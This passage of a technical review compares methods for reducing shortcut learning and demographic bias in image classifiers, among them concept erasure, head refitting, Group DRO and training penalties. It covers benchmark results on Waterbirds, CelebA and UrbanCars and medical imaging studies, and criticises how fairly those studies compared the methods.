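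The argument applies to real networks only if they have learned the right features as well as the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues' test with grey backgrounds suggests that they often have. As further evidence, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, trained networks on CelebA with six methods, from standard training to Group DRO, then froze each network and fitted a new head to group-balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was about 79% to 84% for all six methods. Hill and colleagues caution that no substantial theory yet explains why networks learn both kinds of feature.

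The balance of the data matters more than the refitting itself. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of conflicting to aligned examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the data used to train the network and the data used to refit the head. Refitting brought significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, whereas earlier work had found that it helped even when the two were equally unbalanced. On Waterbirds and a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, a head refitted at a given ratio did about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio.

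In the ShortcutProbe experiments, refitting without group labels reached a much higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than on CelebA. This may be because the held-out Waterbirds images were already fairly balanced, which would be the case if they came from the validation set.

### When balanced data are missing

If the data contain no collapsed lungs without a drain, an engineer cannot balance the four groups, but a projection might still help. In the two-feature example, healthy patients with and without drains differ on average only along x2, so removing that direction leaves x1. This works only if the drain shifts the features in the same way for sick and healthy patients, which the engineer cannot confirm from the available data. None of the comparisons below tests this case.

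When the rare group is small but not empty, removal has no such advantage. TC-LEACE would have to estimate one of its two Waterbirds directions from the 56 waterbirds on land. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the image network used in most of these studies, the formula given earlier gives that estimate an expected squared error of about 39 after whitening. In Jin and colleagues' artificial experiment, an error of about 41 left the deleted direction mostly noise. The backgrounds in Waterbirds may differ much more strongly than the feature in that experiment did, but 56 images are few for either defence.

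### When others will reuse the representation

The case for editing is stronger when several teams use features from the same network. A hospital can refit its own head on balanced data, but it cannot ensure that the other teams will do the same. In the two-feature example, a new head trained on the correlated data would use x2 again unless TC-LEACE had already deleted it.

Deng and colleagues tested this on CelebA with a penalty added during training. For each label, the penalty measures the squared distance between the average features of men and women. It is similar to TC-LEACE, which sets the same differences to zero after training, but the penalty only shrinks them, with no guarantee of removing them. Deng and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted a new head to the original, unbalanced data.

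| Training method | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head on biased data | Accuracy of a gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% |
| Standard with penalty | 54.6% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| Head refitting | 80.6% | 42.2% | 91.9% |
| Head refitting with penalty | 81.9% | 44.4% | 67.5% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

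Group DRO trains the whole network, but with a new head its features were no more robust than those from standard training. The penalty recovered about half of the lost accuracy. It recovered much less for the network trained for head refitting, even though gender was harder to read from those features. Probe accuracy therefore did not reliably predict how a new head would behave.

Further training of the network itself also mostly removed the protection. After 30 more passes through the biased data, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 42.6% without the penalty and 44.4% with it. Head refitting was the exception, at 43.7% without the penalty and 63.5% with it, but the 63.5% figure had a standard deviation of 12.7 points between runs.

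Editing shared features can also harm other tasks. With Group DRO, the penalty reduced a probe's accuracy at detecting lipstick from 88.4% to 67.8%, because lipstick is strongly correlated with gender. When Deng and colleagues reused the features to detect smiling, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.0% to 79.6% for Group DRO but fell for three of the six methods. Anyone editing a shared representation therefore has to know which later tasks may legitimately depend on the deleted information.

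### Head-to-head results

Holstege and colleagues published a comparison of projections in 2024, testing their own method, JSE, against older erasers. It is now mainly of historical interest because it predates TC-LEACE and SPLINCE. The table gives worst-group accuracy when z agreed with y in 90% of the training examples and was unrelated to y in the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
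|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| R-LACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

These benchmarks were modified, with exclamation marks as the MultiNLI shortcut, so the figures cannot be compared with those of other studies.

LEACE reversed the shortcut on Waterbirds. Accuracy fell from 98% to 61% on landbirds over land and rose from 77% to 91% on landbirds over water. When the training data had no shortcut correlation, and so nothing to defend against, every method scored between 87% and 88%, so erasure did no harm.

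Holstege and colleagues describe JSE as the first removal method to compete with reweighting methods, including Group DRO and JTT, on all their datasets. They still recommend it mainly for interpretability, since reweighting is designed only for accuracy under changed conditions.

Deng and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison, because they test their penalty alone, rival defences alone, and combinations of the two. UrbanCars is a set of car images with two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object. The figures are again worst-group accuracies.

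| Defence | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.0% | 43.9% | 56.7% |
| Penalty alone | 83.2% | 54.6% | 82.7% |
| JTT | 80.8% | 81.1% | 56.7% |
| Head refitting | 91.3% | 80.6% | 78.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.8% | 86.3% | 74.1% |
| Head refitting with penalty | 91.4% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 89.9% | 88.0% | 87.5% |

On the two standard benchmarks, the penalty alone did much worse than head refitting or Group DRO, and adding it to either method gained less than two points. The gap is especially large on CelebA, probably in part because aligning the representations of men and women does not correct for the rarity of blond hair. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that retraining the classifier with balanced hair colours raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA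 from 57.6% to 69.6%, without using any information about gender.

The exception is UrbanCars, where the penalty alone beat both rivals. But Deng and colleagues chose the saved versions of these networks by average accuracy, which may have put the rivals at a disadvantage. In their table, Group DRO's average and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars are also the same with and without the penalty. That looks like a transcription error, so the UrbanCars column deserves less trust than the other two.

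A projection can also be combined with inferred groups. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, use one branch of a network to predict the label and another to predict the shortcut. In the MetaShift dataset, for example, cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, so the setting can act as a shortcut. They delete from each branch the directions that the other branch's head uses, and train both with Group DRO. The inferred shortcut labels come from an image-generating model that splits pictures into separate concepts, with an optional second set from an earlier method, XRM.

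| Inferred labels | Projection | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set | No | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% |
| One set | Yes | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% |
| Two sets | No | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Two sets | Yes | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% |

The projection helped on all three datasets only when both sets of labels were used. The rows marked "Yes" also add the second branch, which may explain part of the improvement. Label quality mattered more. When the projection was used with one set of labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.3% for random labels, 83.3% for inferred labels and 90.4% for true labels.

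Some methods combine removal with retraining. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) studies classifiers that first score an image on human-readable concepts. A user deletes the spurious concepts, and the method retrains the model after blending images of those concepts into the aligned examples. This consistently improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and MetaShift. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, instead edit the concepts active in each image, and report an 11.0% improvement over comparable methods on Waterbirds.

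None of these studies compares TC-LEACE with Group DRO and head refitting on the same network. In theory, TC-LEACE should avoid LEACE's reversal, but any advantage over balanced data is untested.

### Why rankings change between studies

Results from standard training vary widely between studies. Three 2026 studies trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds this way and reported worst-group accuracies of 57.3% (Kumar), 69.1% (Gourabathina and colleagues) and 79.0% (Deng and colleagues). Kumar's method raised accuracy by 23.5 points, but the result was less than two points above Deng and colleagues' result from standard training. The method may still be good, since it achieved most of the benefit of using true group labels in Kumar's own experiment. But Kumar used only one dataset and one training run, and did not compare the method with other ways of inferring groups.

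Copied baseline figures also make the comparisons less reliable. Zhao and colleagues took most of their rivals' figures from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods on their own network. Deng and colleagues reran theirs, but the published results they list are inconsistent. For head refitting on CelebA with a ResNet-50, one table gives 92.9% and another gives 80.7%. Neither matches the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported for CelebA, and 92.9% was their figure for Waterbirds.

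Access to labels can matter more than the method. JSE, TC-LEACE and the alignment penalty need training examples labelled for z, so the fair comparison is with Group DRO and head refitting, which also use them. JTT trains without those labels, but the settings behind its best-known results were chosen with them. Gourabathina and colleagues reran JTT on CelebA without any group labels and got 48.3%, against 81.1% in the original paper. Part of that difference could come from the new implementation.

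Their experiments on records of heart patients, with groups defined by age and sex, provide a cleaner example. They tested automatic feature reweighting, which refits the head with more weight on examples where the network gave the true label a low probability. Worst-group accuracy was 87.6% when they used group labels to choose the settings and 52.7% when they did not.

Even the choice of when to stop a training run can determine the result. In one of Deng and colleagues' runs, which combined JTT with a strong penalty, the saved network with the best average validation accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy reached 73.9% on the test set. Zhao and colleagues also chose networks by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation data, although they list their method as using no group labels.

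A fair test would start every defence from the same trained network and use the same labels, held-out data and number of tuning attempts for each. For removal, it should also report the accuracy of a new head trained on biased data, because editing the features has its clearest potential advantage in that setting.

### Evidence from medicine

Medical studies are a harder test because the classifier moves to a new hospital, where many things change at once. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether classifiers use a patient's demographic group as a shortcut. They used six collections of chest X-rays, as well as images of skin and eyes, and tested defences including balanced sampling, Group DRO and adversarial training that hides the patient's group.

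These corrections narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups on data like the training data. The gaps did not reliably stay narrow at other hospitals, so the fairest model at the first hospital was often not the fairest elsewhere. But models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest in new settings. This gives some support for removal and is a reason to consider how much of this information a model encodes when choosing among candidates. However, this correlation across trained models does not prove that deleting the information from a given model would make it fairer.

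In December 2025, Kun-Hsing Yu's group at Harvard Medical School reported a more favourable result in *Cell Reports Medicine*, for cancer diagnosis from microscope slides. The group found significant differences in performance by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks it examined. Its method, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning, which moves some examples' representations closer together and others further apart, to emphasize differences between cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups. It reduced the disparities by about 88%, and by about 91% in 15 outside cohorts.

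FAIR-Path changes how the network learns its features, so its success does not show that a projection applied afterward would work as well. Both medical studies also focus on gaps between groups. A gap can shrink because performance drops for the better-served group, so studies should report worst-group accuracy alongside it.

Simple balancing is also competitive in medicine. On the CheXpert X-rays, Gourabathina and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6% by retraining the classifier with balanced diagnoses, without demographic labels. Their own method, which corrects the head only along a few directions where errors concentrate, reached 75.3%.

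Incomplete group labels may even do harm. Head refitting scored 75.8% on CheXpert without demographic labels but 63.9% when the team knew only the patients' race and measured accuracy across combinations of race and gender. The second figure varied by more than ten points between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Gourabathina and colleagues also prove that leaving a group out of Group DRO can make the error on that group higher than under standard training. An eraser has the same limitation, since it removes only the attributes that someone has labelled.
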